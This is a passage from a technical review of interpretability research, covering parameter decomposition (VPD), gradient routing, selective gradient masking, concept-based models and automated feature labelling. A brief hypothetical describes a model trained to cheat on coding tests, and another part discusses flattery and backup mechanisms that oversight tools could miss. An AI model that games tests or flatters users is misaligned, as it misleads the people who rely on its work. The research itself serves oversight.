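Here V is the direction that subcomponent c reads and U the direction that it writes. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, in case the model packs in extra mechanisms through superposition. The remainder Δ guarantees that the sum is exact. Because it can be a matrix of any rank, it could hide a lot of computation, so one loss term keeps it small (N is the number of weights):

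$$L_\Delta=\frac1N\sum_{i,j}\Delta_{ij}^2$$

A second network then takes the model's activations as input and gives every subcomponent a causal importance g, between 0 and 1, at every token position. A value of 0 means that removing all or part of the subcomponent at that position should not change the model's output, and a value of 1 means that it must stay. The remainder always gets 0. This step matters because the weights alone don't show which connections the model uses on real text.

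The importances set the range of the masks, the numbers that multiply each subcomponent when the model runs:

$$m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c,\qquad W'=\sum_c m_cU_cV_c^\top+m_\Delta\Delta$$

Each r can be any value from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 therefore always has a mask of 1, one with importance 0.6 can have any mask from 0.6 to 1, and one with importance 0 can have any mask from 0 to 1.

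VPD runs the model with the masked matrices and compares its predictions with the original's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical:

$$L_{\text{recon}}(r)=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}D\big(f(x_b\,|\,W),\,f(x_b\,|\,W'(r))\big)$$

Two of the five loss terms use this formula. The stochastic loss uses random r values, while the adversarial loss uses r values that an optimiser adjusts to maximise the divergence. To save compute, the optimiser takes only three steps for each training step and keeps its r values from one batch to the next.

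So far VPD could do perfectly well by giving every subcomponent an importance of 1. The last two terms prevent this. For a batch of B texts with T tokens each, let s be a subcomponent's total importance, with each value raised to a power p:

$$s_c=\sum_{b,t}g_{b,t,c}^{\,p},\qquad L_{\text{imp}}=\frac{1}{BT}\sum_c s_c,\qquad L_{\text{freq}}=\frac{1}{BT}\sum_c s_c\log_2(1+s_c)$$

The importance loss pushes down the number of needed subcomponents. During training, p falls from 2 to 0.4, which makes the loss behave more and more like a count of them.

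The frequency loss discourages subcomponents from doing two unrelated jobs. Suppose the model needs one such subcomponent at four positions, two for each job. Splitting it into one subcomponent per job leaves the importance loss unchanged, since 2 + 2 = 4, but lowers the frequency loss from 4 × log₂ 5, about 9.3, to 2 × 2 × log₂ 3, about 6.3. Bushnaq and colleagues added this term after finding subcomponents that did one job when they read a positive value and another when they read a negative one, much like the two poles of a neuron. They don't claim that it is the right measure. There is no agreed definition of how simple a part of a network is, and they describe frequency and rank as stand-ins for one.

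With the settings from their main experiment, the whole loss is

$$L=0.5\,L_{\text{adv}}+0.5\,L_{\text{stoch}}+0.0002\,L_{\text{imp}}+0.0001\,L_{\text{freq}}+10^7L_\Delta$$

### Results on a 67M-parameter model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the token embeddings, and split all 24 of its attention and MLP matrices. They started with 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were still in use after training. The model needed an average of 205 at each token position, or about 2% of those in use. In an automated test, the subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features once very small importances were ignored.

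The network that predicts importances is much larger than the model it describes. It is an eight-layer transformer, and its published dimensions imply roughly 540 million parameters.

The table shows how well the split model predicts text with different subcomponents left on. "Compute recovered" is the share of the original model's training compute that it had used when its loss matched the split model's.

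| What stays switched on | Loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Importances used directly as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

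The remainder holds very little, so the subcomponents contain nearly all of the model. Choosing the right 2% of them for each token is harder. With only the chosen subcomponents switched on, the model predicts text about as well as it did 12% of the way through training. The last stretch of training reduced the loss only slightly, so this result is better than the 12% figure suggests. The only comparable figure that Bushnaq and colleagues found was 10%, for an SAE with 16 million features that replaced a single layer of GPT-4. GPT-4 is a very different model, so the comparison is loose. But much of what the model learned late in training seems to depend on subcomponents that VPD marks as unneeded. Fine-tuning may also work through such small effects, which a developer who looked only at the needed subcomponents would miss.

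The adversarial results are more mixed. An optimiser given 20 steps to find damaging masks reached a divergence of 0.83, which roughly means that the masked model gave the original's likely tokens a bit less than half their usual probability. The divergence rose to 1.35 after 40 steps, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320, by which point the model's predictions were useless. All of this damage came from masking subcomponents (and the remainder) that VPD had marked as wholly or partly removable.

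Perfect robustness is probably the wrong goal. In the example of 100 small shifts, the subcomponents might be idle circuits that add a little noise, and it would be odd to call them all important just because an optimiser can line up the noise. Bushnaq and colleagues make this argument and suggest requiring robustness only to removals that someone might realistically carry out, though they say they don't know how much robustness is enough. Guiding training may require more than editing by hand does, because training is also an optimiser. It can make small changes to thousands of supposedly irrelevant subcomponents at once, and nothing stops those changes from lining up.

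### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained transcoders on the same model and replaced all four MLP layers with them. For the same number of active parts, VPD raised the loss less than the transcoders did, under each of three ways of counting parts. The comparison gives VPD an advantage because VPD trains on the model's final predictions, while the transcoders were trained only to match the output of each layer.

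When the transcoders were also trained on final predictions, VPD lost its lead. The best transcoders raised the loss by about 0.2, against 0.3 to 0.4 for VPD. But they worked poorly on activations unlike those they had trained on. Transcoders trained on clean activations from the original model raised the loss by about 3 when they received activations that earlier transcoders had distorted. Those trained on distorted activations failed on clean ones, apparently because they had learned to correct for each other's errors, which a faithful copy of a layer would not need to do. The loss increase for VPD barely changed between the two conditions. For someone who wants to know what a layer does, this seems a better argument for VPD than the first comparison.

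VPD also seems to avoid feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues ran it with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents, and each run ended with between 6,500 and 7,000 in use. (This count uses a stricter definition of "in use" than the 9,972 figure.) Transcoders used nearly every feature available, whether the dictionary had 4,000 or 32,000. The rule about removal discourages splitting. If VPD broke one mechanism into ten narrow versions and marked only one as needed at a time, random and adversarial masks would switch some of the others back on, and the output would be too large.

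A second piece of evidence is weaker. In the small transcoder dictionary, 57% of features had more than one close match in the large one, compared with 2.7% of subcomponents in VPD's smallest run. But VPD's subcomponents don't match well between runs, so few of them could have had two matches. Across random seeds, the average similarity between a subcomponent and its closest counterpart was 0.48 for write directions and 0.52 for read directions, while ordinary single-layer transcoders averaged 0.81. A network may have many equally faithful splits, as Bushnaq and colleagues suspect, but a developer who ran VPD twice would still get two noticeably different lists of parts, as with SAEs.

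### Attention spread over several heads

An attention layer contains several heads, six in this model. At each position, a head computes a query and compares it with a key from every position up to that one. It then copies information from the positions whose keys match best. Researchers usually treat each head as one part. In layer 1 of this model, several heads attend to the previous token, but researchers would normally call only head 1 the previous-token head, because it puts about 60% of its attention there.

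VPD splits the query and key matrices across all heads together, so a single subcomponent can have weights in every head. The score that head h gives to position t′ when the model is at position t then becomes a sum, with one term for each pair of a query subcomponent c and a key subcomponent k:

$$\text{score}_h=\sum_{c,k}\,(V_c\cdot x_t)\,\big(U_c^h\cdot R\,U_k^h\big)\,(V_k\cdot x_{t'})$$

The outer factors measure how strongly the two positions activate the two subcomponents. The middle factor measures how well the subcomponents match in that head. R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the positions, so a pair of subcomponents can match well at one distance and badly at another.

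The pair that stood out was query subcomponent 316, which the model needs at 96.7% of positions, and key subcomponent 329, which it needs at 99.8%. In several heads, the two match best at short distances. When the team removed subcomponent 316, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended there strongly. Removing any other query subcomponent made no visible difference. This is good evidence that the layer has a single mechanism for attending to recent tokens, spread across several heads. A developer who froze only head 1 to protect this mechanism during fine-tuning would leave much of it free to change. The heads appear to copy different information from the recent tokens, though the team considers the evidence for that weak.

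Subcomponent 316 also pairs with other subcomponents. With key subcomponent 119, which activates on punctuation, brackets and newlines, it directs attention to the last syntactic boundary, often much further back than the previous token. So "looks at the previous token" would be a wrong label for 316 alone, and it is better to name the pair.

Activation and importance also differ for query subcomponent 308. It activates on most forms of "to be" and similar verbs, but it is usually important only after words such as "it" or "there", as in "there is", because it matches a key only in those cases. A label based on its activations would therefore be far too broad.

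In the LessWrong discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a commenter who appears to be one of the authors says that VPD would have difficulty separating several circuits in one layer if the model used all of them at every position. The model uses subcomponents 316 and 329 at nearly every position, so each may contain more than one mechanism.

### Larger models

The team called VPD "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale" when announcing it in May 2026, in a post available as audio from LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026). The published evidence does not yet support this claim.

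Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tried VPD on one matrix each from GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. They are at the University of Florida and have no apparent connection to Goodfire. In one test, a language model had to pick out the one text in five that did not activate a subcomponent. Guessing would score 0.20. With VPD's subcomponents, the model scored 0.37 on GPT-2 small, 0.20 on Gemma and 0.22 on Qwen. In another test, the researchers picked an SAE feature and deleted the subcomponents that seemed to affect it most. On all three models, this was no more precise than deleting subcomponents at random.

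Cao and colleagues attribute the problem to VPD's training signal, which comes only from the model's final predictions. In a deep model, one matrix affects those predictions only through many later layers. Their method instead trains subcomponents to reproduce the matrix's output, and ties each one to a feature that switches it on and off. It scored between 0.57 and 0.68 on the odd-one-out test, and its deletions were about three to seven times as precise as random ones.

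These results are not conclusive evidence against VPD. The team was promoting a rival method and trained VPD on 2 billion tokens, while the original experiment used about 13 billion. According to the VPD paper, several settings also need careful tuning for each new model. The rival method drops the rule that unneeded subcomponents must be removable in any combination, so it may be easier to interpret without being more faithful. It also relies on a learned dictionary of features, which probably brings back some of the problems with SAEs. But the poor editing result on GPT-2 small is hard to explain by scale alone, since that model, excluding embeddings, is only about three times the size of the one on which VPD worked.

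*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) takes less compute because it splits only the part of a model that handles certain data into subcomponents. Everything else stays in an unsplit remainder. On the chosen data, an optimiser is used to damage the output by removing the remainder, so the subcomponents have to be enough by themselves. The remainder stays fully on for all other data. Sharkey is at Goodfire and also worked on VPD, and Vigouroux was at MATS, a research training programme.

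For the 67M-parameter model, they extracted the subcomponents that process CSS, the language for styling web pages. This took about 7% of the compute of the full split and produced 1,638 subcomponents. With only those switched on, the model stayed fairly close to the original on CSS (a divergence of about 0.6) but failed on every other language they tried. They also used two short Python prompts to apply the method to a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside the embeddings, which is still far smaller than a commercial model.

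The targeted version would suit fine-tuning, where a developer mostly cares about the parts of the network that one dataset involves. But its subcomponents depend heavily on the data chosen. On two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", it found 77 subcomponents in the 67M-parameter model, while the full split marked 1,708 as needed on the same text. This is partly because two mechanisms that always operate together in the chosen data can merge into one subcomponent.

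It can also miss backup mechanisms. Models sometimes have several mechanisms for the same job, and a method that looks for the smallest sufficient set of subcomponents need not find them all. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a small network that learned one copying task twice, and their method missed many of the duplicate subcomponents. They found tentative signs of the same problem in the CSS split but not in the Python one. The full version of VPD has the same weakness in principle. If a developer suppressed every subcomponent on such a list to stop a model learning something, training could still strengthen a backup missing from the list.

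## Assigning roles to parts during training

The methods described so far start from a trained model, and someone then has to work out what its parts do. Developers can instead choose a role first, such as "knowledge of biology", reserve part of the network for it, and train the model so that the part fills the role. This moves the labelling from the parts to the training data, because the training process needs labels that show which examples are about biology.

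None of the research in this section comes from Goodfire. Assigning roles during training has worked well for broad topics in small models, and the company Guide Labs has built an 8-billion-parameter model around named concepts. But the roles cover only what somebody thought of beforehand, and some information ends up outside the part meant for it.

### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed letting examples of a chosen kind change only a chosen part of the network. Their method puts a mask on the gradients. If a layer's activations are a, and m is a list of ones and zeros chosen for the current example, the layer passes on

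$$a' = m\,a + (1-m)\,\text{stop}(a)$$

Here "stop" leaves the value unchanged but blocks the gradient. With activations (2, 3) and a mask of (1, 0), the layer still outputs (2, 3), so the prediction is the same as without the mask. But the gradient reaches only the weights that produced the 2.

An early test used a small network that compresses an image of a handwritten digit into 32 numbers and then reconstructs the image. Cloud and colleagues routed the digits 0–4 to the first 16 numbers and 5–9 to the other 16. To check the split, they trained a separate decoder to reconstruct every digit from the second 16 numbers alone. It could reconstruct 5–9 but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. A network trained on only one of these sets of digits normally reconstructs the other set well too, so this result was not guaranteed.

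They also applied the method to a single word, "California", in a language model with 303 million parameters. Whenever "California" was the next token, they blocked the gradient on all but one number of the residual stream in the middle layers. After training, that number promoted "California" most strongly, but it also promoted "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", though they had not routed those words there. Adding to this number was enough to steer the model towards writing about California.

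Cloud and colleagues use the term "absorption" for this spread to related material. Absorption helps when the data's labels are incomplete, since the reserved part picks up related examples that the labels missed. It also makes the part's role broader than its name, so a developer who deleted the "California" number would probably damage some of the model's information about Oregon.

Routing also works in reinforcement learning, at least in a toy setting. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to walk to two kinds of square, diamonds and ghosts, with a separate module for each. Removing the ghost module then steered the agent towards diamonds, even when only 1% of the training data had labels.

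### Selective Gradient Masking

Masking activations has two drawbacks. In the example above, the weights that carry the 3 to the next layer can still change, because their gradient never passes through the mask. Blocking the gradient at the mask also alters the gradients for earlier layers, which disrupts training. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) fixed both problems by computing all the gradients normally, then setting some of the weight gradients to zero just before the update.

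Their method, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), reserves a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for a target topic. After training, the developer can remove the topic by setting the reserved weights to zero. The treatment of each example depends on its label:

| Training example | Forward pass | Backward pass | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target topic | Normal | Gradients on ordinary weights set to zero | Reserved only |
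| Labelled as something else | Reserved weights set to zero | Normal | Ordinary only |
| Unlabelled | Normal | Normal | Both |

If the reserved weights are switched off while the model trains on other topics, the rest of the model learns to work without them, so deleting them later does less damage.

In the first experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64M-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the topic to remove. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer, about 3% of each. They moved some Spanish stories into the unlabelled data to imitate a classifier that fails to detect them all. The main comparison was data filtering, which drops the stories labelled as Spanish and trains on everything else.

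Filtering got worse quickly as it missed more Spanish stories. SGTM removed more knowledge of Spanish than filtering did at every error rate above zero, and more than the original gradient routing. But the SGTM model was worse at English than the filtered model. With 1% of the Spanish stories missed, its final English loss was about what the filtered model had reached 80% of the way through training.

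Shilov and colleagues also measured how much Spanish leaked into the ordinary weights. When the labels missed 20% of the Spanish data (144 million tokens), the model with its reserved part deleted was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore 965,000 / 144,000,000, or about 0.7%. It stayed between 0.5% and 2% when the labels missed up to 40%. Filtering has 100% leakage by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from whatever gets through. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8M to 64M parameters, though commercial models are far larger.

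### Why unlabelled examples end up in the reserved part

Training on labelled stories can make the reserved neurons respond more strongly to Spanish, so that unlabelled Spanish stories also change their weights more than the others, though nothing in the method forces this. Suppose a reserved neuron has an activation of 2 on Spanish text, an ordinary neuron has 0.2, and both contribute to the correct next token's score. If the model gives that token a probability of 50%, the gradient on its score is −0.5. Multiplying this by each neuron's activation gives the gradient for its output weight. The result is −1 for the reserved neuron and −0.1 for the ordinary one, so the reserved neuron's weight changes ten times as fast.

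The effect also reinforces itself. Once the reserved neuron has raised the probability to 90%, the gradient on the score is only −0.1. The gradient for the ordinary neuron's weight drops to −0.02, so the ordinary neuron learns little from then on.

Measurements from the bilingual model partly support this explanation. With all masks off, Spanish stories produced much larger gradients, relative to the size of the weights, in the reserved weights than in the ordinary ones. English stories did the opposite. However, the ordinary weights received gradients of nearly the same size from Spanish as from English, which is hard to reconcile with leakage of about 1%. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size. A developer who judged leakage by gradient size alone would have badly overestimated it here.

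### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

The second experiment used more realistic labels. Shilov and colleagues trained a 254M-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons per layer for biology. Wikipedia's classifier gave each article only one topic, so articles labeled as medicine or chemistry still contained plenty of biology.

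They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which dropped only the biology articles, and a strict one, which also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table converts each model's final loss into compute. A figure of 95% means a model trained on all the data could have reached the same loss with 95% less compute than it used.

| Test articles | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
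|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |

The filtered models do better on general knowledge because they used the compute saved on biology to train on other articles. SGTM's penalty there is small (Shilov and colleagues give it as 5% in this analysis and 6% elsewhere). It learned less biology than either filtered model, but kept much of the medicine and chemistry that the strict filter removed. Still, 38% is a substantial loss for neighbouring subjects that nobody wanted to remove. Repeating the experiment with military topics gave much the same pattern.

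To test whether the biology knowledge was gone, the team fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other articles until its biology loss matched that of a model trained on everything. A model treated with RMU, a standard unlearning method that corrupts a finished model's activations on the unwanted topic, needed 50 steps, or 13 million biology tokens. SGTM needed 350 steps, or 92 million tokens. The strict filter also needed 350 steps, and the weak filter needed 325. SGTM is about seven times as hard to undo as RMU, but about as hard as filtering. The SGTM model's biology loss also fell faster at first than that of a weakly filtered model with similar general ability, so some of the knowledge was probably only superficially removed.

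Even before the deletion, the SGTM model was poor at biology, with a compute penalty of 85%, although it had trained on all the biology articles. The small reserved part had to learn nearly everything by itself. This matters to anyone who wants to use a named part and not just delete it. Enlarging that part and letting biology examples change some shared weights as well cut the penalty before deletion to 30%, but the penalty after deletion fell from 99% to 88%, so more biology remained in the model. Strict separation seems to get in the way of learning, and this could limit the method more than the 5% does.

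These results are all measurements of loss, on models too small to be tested for dangerous knowledge. Deleting a part also can't stop a user from putting the missing information in the prompt.

### A model built around named concepts

SGTM gives one role to one part, while Steerling-8B has 33,732 named concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how Guide Labs built it. Steerling is a diffusion language model, so it learns to fill in masked tokens and writes text in blocks of 64 tokens instead of strictly from left to right. Guide Labs offers the model through its own product, so it has a commercial interest in the results, as Goodfire has in the results it reports.

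The company first needed concept labels for the training data. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, and software grouped the roughly 500 million resulting tags into concepts. A smaller model then learned to apply the concepts and labelled the entire corpus, about 11 billion passages.

Each label records that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, but not at which token. Training therefore combines the concept's activations k at the passage's masked tokens into the probability that at least one of them expresses the concept:

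$$k^{\text{passage}} = 1-\prod_t (1-k_t)$$

If the activations at three tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. Training raises this number when the passage has the label and lowers it when it doesn't.

The concepts sit between the last layer and the output. There the model splits its final activations h into three terms:

$$h=\sum_i k_iK_i+\sum_j u_jU_j+\varepsilon$$

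Each named concept i has an activation kᵢ and a direction Kᵢ. The second sum has the same form and covers 101,196 more concepts, which training discovers and which are not named in advance. The remainder ε is whatever is left of h. The step from h to the token scores is linear, so the score for "Paris" is exactly the sum of the contributions from each concept and the remainder.

The remainder makes the sum exact however poorly the concepts describe the model, and Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a model could rely mostly on the remainder. To discourage this, they trained the unnamed concepts to reproduce what the named ones leave out, and randomly dropped the remainder during training. In the finished base model, the concepts accounted for about 88% of the size of the contributions to a prediction, and 89% after instruction tuning. But this figure counts named and unnamed concepts together,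 so the named concepts' share could be much lower. Removing the remainder would bring the figure to 100% by construction, but when the team tried this on a smaller model, its performance dropped sharply.

A concept can also encode information that its name doesn't cover. If a "sports" concept helps to predict the next token, the prediction loss may push other useful information into it, such as the gender of the athletes. Madsen and colleagues call this concept leakage. To limit it, they replaced the model's own concept activations with the correct labels during pretraining, at a rate that fell from 100% to 50%. In a smaller test run where the rate fell to zero, a language model scored the match between the concepts' names and the words they promote at about 2.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.7 otherwise. The final model scored 3.8, so a fair number of its concepts presumably still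 promote words that fit their names only loosely.

Instruction tuning raised that score slightly but nearly doubled the measure of overlap between named and unnamed concepts, from 1.5 to 2.9, even though the team kept a loss term that penalises such overlap throughout the tuning.

Steering needed its own training. When the team added a concept's direction to the pretrained model's activations, the text expressed the concept more strongly than when they asked for it in the prompt (1.07 against 0.91, out of 2). But the writing quality was much lower (0.97 against 1.59), and some of the rarer concepts never activated, however strongly the team added their directions. The model had learned to use these directions, but its training hadn't included examples of them being added from outside. After the next stage of training, which included such examples, the steering scores rose to 1.25 for the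 concept and 1.06 for quality. This suggests a general risk in guiding training: acting on parts can work poorly at first even when they were labeled in advance and are in the model's direct path to its output.

It is hard to tell how much the concepts lower Steerling's performance. The base model averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six older open models of similar size averaged about 58%. The gap was wider after instruction tuning, when Steerling averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks and five other models averaged about 45%. The concepts don't account for the whole gap, because the other models used 2 to 16 times as much compute and a poorly chosen masking schedule during pretraining also hurt Steerling's performance.

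Comparisons of small models with and without the concepts are fairer. Madsen and colleagues conclude from them that the concepts reduce performance only slightly and that the reduction does not grow with scale. However, the concepts make up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters and only 4% of Steerling. The team acknowledges that this holds back the smallest models and makes the improvement with scale look steeper than it is. I think it is plausible, but not yet established, that the reduction is small.

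### Anchoring a concept with very few labels

Labelling 11 billion passages is a lot of work if a developer cares about only a handful of concepts. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, tried to fix one concept in place with about 83 labelled examples out of 96,064. They chose a direction v for the concept in advance and added a loss to the labelled examples only:

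$$L_{\text{anchor}}=1-\hat z\cdot v$$

Here ẑ is the network's internal representation of the example, scaled to length 1. The loss is 0 when ẑ points along v and 1 when the two are perpendicular. A second loss, applied to all examples, keeps their representations from bunching together. Unlabelled examples that resemble the labelled ones then tend to end up near them, much as in gradient routing.

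Their networks only compressed and reconstructed colours, using four or five internal numbers, with red anchored to the first. Removing that direction from the activations at run time prevented the networks from reconstructing red accurately but left the other test colours intact. Permanently deleting the weights for the first number caused equally large errors for red and cyan. Cyan is the opposite of red, and its reconstruction had apparently come to depend on the same number.

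Fraser and Wielopolski solved this by adding a loss that pushed every example away from the reserved number, so that only the pull on labelled examples could bring red back. Deleting the weights then removed only red. These results come from the most selective of the best models among 60 training runs, and the deletions varied a good deal in selectivity. Experiments on colours are unlikely to tell us much about language, where concepts overlap and people disagree about labels. But the cyan result shows that a reserved part can acquire an unassigned second role, which a test limited to colours near red would have missed.

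### Making parts easier to find without naming them

OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, from November 2025, are a compromise between assigning roles and searching for them after training. Training forces most of the weights to be exactly zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. Nobody decides in advance what any neuron will do, but researchers have far fewer connections to trace afterwards.

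In a small model trained on Python code, the researchers looked for the parts that choose the right quotation mark to close a string. They removed everything the task did not need, which left a set of parts small enough to interpret. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double marks, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string. People still had to label what each part does, and those labels could be wrong.

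Sparse models need far more compute than ordinary ones to reach the same ability. The researchers also struggled to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. For now, these limits make sparse models more useful for studying how networks compute than for building products.

### Choosing roles before training or finding parts afterwards

Assigning roles avoids some problems with splitting a finished model. Two SAEs trained with different random seeds can produce quite different lists of features, whereas Steerling would have the same list of named concepts if Guide Labs retrained it. Madsen and colleagues argue that this is the main weakness of explaining a model afterwards. Ordinary training rewards good predictions and doesn't require the network to have parts that people can separate and name.

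The drawback is that the list contains only what someone put on it. guydar makes this objection to gradient routing in *Localization By Design via Semantic Dropout Masks*. A developer might reserve one part for flattery and another for biology, then train on data that teaches the model to cheat on coding tests. Neither part would show the cheating. Steerling's unnamed concepts might, but someone would first have to work out what they mean, as with labelling SAE features.

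As an alternative, guydar suggests computing a mask from the meaning of each text, so that similar texts change overlapping sets of weights. To locate a behaviour later, a developer would collect examples of it and see which weights their masks have in common. No one would need to name the behaviour before training. The proposal is untested, and guydar expects behaviours that often occur together to be hard to separate.

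The same post gives a reason for leakage in gradient routing. Every example passes through all the weights, and the mask controls only which weights change. The reserved part therefore learns to work with whatever the ordinary weights already compute, and the ordinary weights can come to rely on the reserved part. SGTM switches off the reserved weights for examples labelled as another topic, which should reduce that reliance. But in the Wikipedia experiment it did this for only 10% of the articles on other subjects. The other 90% were unlabelled and passed through both the reserved and ordinary weights.

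Timing is also a practical obstacle. SGTM and Steerling both assign roles from the start of pretraining, while McGrath expects intentional design to be most useful after pretraining. A developer who already has a trained model would have to retrain from scratch or split the model as it is. If the developer only wants to keep one concept out during post-training, filtering the data may be enough. For a new model, it could make sense to reserve parts for a few topics the developer is sure to care about, such as dangerous biology, and to search for everything else later.

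## Writing a label for each part and scoring it

Searching a finished model for its parts produces numbered parts, such as "query subcomponent 316", with no description of what they do. A large model has far too many parts for people to study one at a time, so researchers use language models to write the labels. This is inexpensive, and the labels are often roughly right, but the usual scores make them look more reliable than they are. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on networks with random weights can score almost as well as SAEs trained on networks that have been trained.

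### How a language model writes a label

Most methods resemble the one in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024). The team ran 10 million tokens of text through a model and recorded where each SAE feature was active. For each feature, they gave a second language model 40 snippets of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed, and asked for a short description. They then gave a scoring model the description and some new snippets, and it had to predict where the feature was active. Writing descriptions for a million features would cost about $200.

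Bushnaq and colleagues labelled VPD's subcomponents in a similar way. For each of the 10,000 most frequently active subcomponents, they gave Gemini 3.1 Pro up to 30 randomly chosen places where its causal importance was above 0.1, with 20 tokens of context on each side. They also gave it lists of the tokens that tended to occur there or come next, and warned it that positive and negative activations might have different meanings. Gemini returned an eight-word label and a short explanation.

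### Labels for inputs and labels for outputs

These recipes mostly produce input labels, which describe the text on which a part is active. An output label describes the part's effect on what the model writes. For the neuron in the small transformer, the input label would be "mentions France" and the output label would be "makes 'Paris' more likely". A developer who wants to guide training needs both. If a training example strengthens the neuron, the developer can use the input label to predict which texts the model will treat differently, and the output label to predict what will change.

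Some parts are easy to describe only by the text that activates them, or only by their effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words about reputation, but found no simple pattern in the text that activates it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) reports that combining the two kinds of description describes a feature more faithfully than using either alone.

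In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) labelled each feature's input and output separately. Among features with reliable labels for both, the two meanings differed in 70.7% of cases. For example, a feature might be active on words for cats and promote words such as "cute" and "lovely". The share depends on how strictly one compares meanings, but the "John" neuron, whose input label left out the word it promoted, is clearly not a rare exception.

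### What each score measures

| Score | Task for the scoring model | What a high value shows |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Use the label to predict how active the part is on each token | The label predicts where the part is active and how strongly |
| Detection | Use the label to decide whether the part is active anywhere in a snippet | The label describes the right kind of text |
| Fuzzing | Use the label to decide whether the marked tokens are the active ones | The label describes the right tokens |
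| Intruder detection | Find the one snippet in five that does not activate the part, without a label | The snippets that activate the part have something in common |

Paulo and colleagues point out that a label that names the right tokens but ignores their context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so it helps to compare the two scores. None of the four scores measures how a part affects the output. Measuring that requires switching the part off or changing it.

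Intruder detection scores the part rather than its label, so a part can pass even if its label is wrong. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) took the test themselves on 56 features from a small language model. They found the intruder 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and 78% when the snippets came from the strongest activations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly agreed with them about which features were easy (a correlation of about 0.85), although it usually scored lower. A language model therefore seems a reasonable substitute for a person on this task.

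Bushnaq and colleagues used the same test to compare VPD's subcomponents with transcoder features. Ignoring causal importances below 0.1 greatly improved VPD's scores. With that cutoff, VPD did about as well as transcoders trained in the usual way, to match each layer's output, and better than transcoders trained on the model's final predictions. However, a cutoff might also have helped the transcoders, since Paulo and Belrose found that weak activations are harder to interpret in SAEs too. VPD scored poorly on larger models in a similar test by Cao and colleagues.

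Bushnaq and colleagues defend the cutoff by noting that ignoring the small importances barely changes the model's predictions. This argument is fair when describing the finished model but less convincing for guiding training, because training could strengthen a role that is now too weak to affect the score or the label.

### Why a 90% score can mean 8%

Scoring tests often contain similar numbers of active and inactive examples, but most parts are rarely active on ordinary text. Suppose a part is active on 1% of tokens. A scoring model that uses its label picks out 90% of the active tokens and, by mistake, 10% of the inactive ones. On a balanced test, it is right 90% of the time. On 10,000 tokens of ordinary text, the counts are:

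| | Part active | Part inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring model picks the token | 90 | 990 |
| Scoring model does not pick it | 10 | 8,910 |

The part is active on only 90 of the 1,080 tokens the scoring model picks, or about 8%. For half its picks to be right, the model's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.9%. Many SAE features are active far less often. According to Paulo and colleagues, a typical feature activates in less than 0.01% of contexts. At that frequency, with a 10% false-alarm rate, fewer than one pick in a thousand would be right.

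How much this matters depends on how the developer uses the label. If the developer sees that a training example activates the part and then reads the label, the label will fit about 90% of the time. But if the developer searches the labels for "flattery" and blocks the matching part, this would not affect most of the flattery, because the part is active on only 8% of the tokens that fit its label.

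In this example, the label's recall is 90% and its precision is 8%. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows why neither number is enough by itself, using a neuron that is active on pictures of pets, which are three of the six animal pictures. The label "animal" gets perfect recall although it is too broad, and "dog" gets perfect precision although it is too narrow.

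Oikarinen and colleagues also checked whether 18 common measures give a lower score when a correct label becomes much too narrow or much too broad. Only five passed, including correlation and F1, which combines precision and recall. Even F1 needs a realistic test set, because for the part above it would be 0.90 on the balanced test and about 0.15 on ordinary text.

### How labels go wrong

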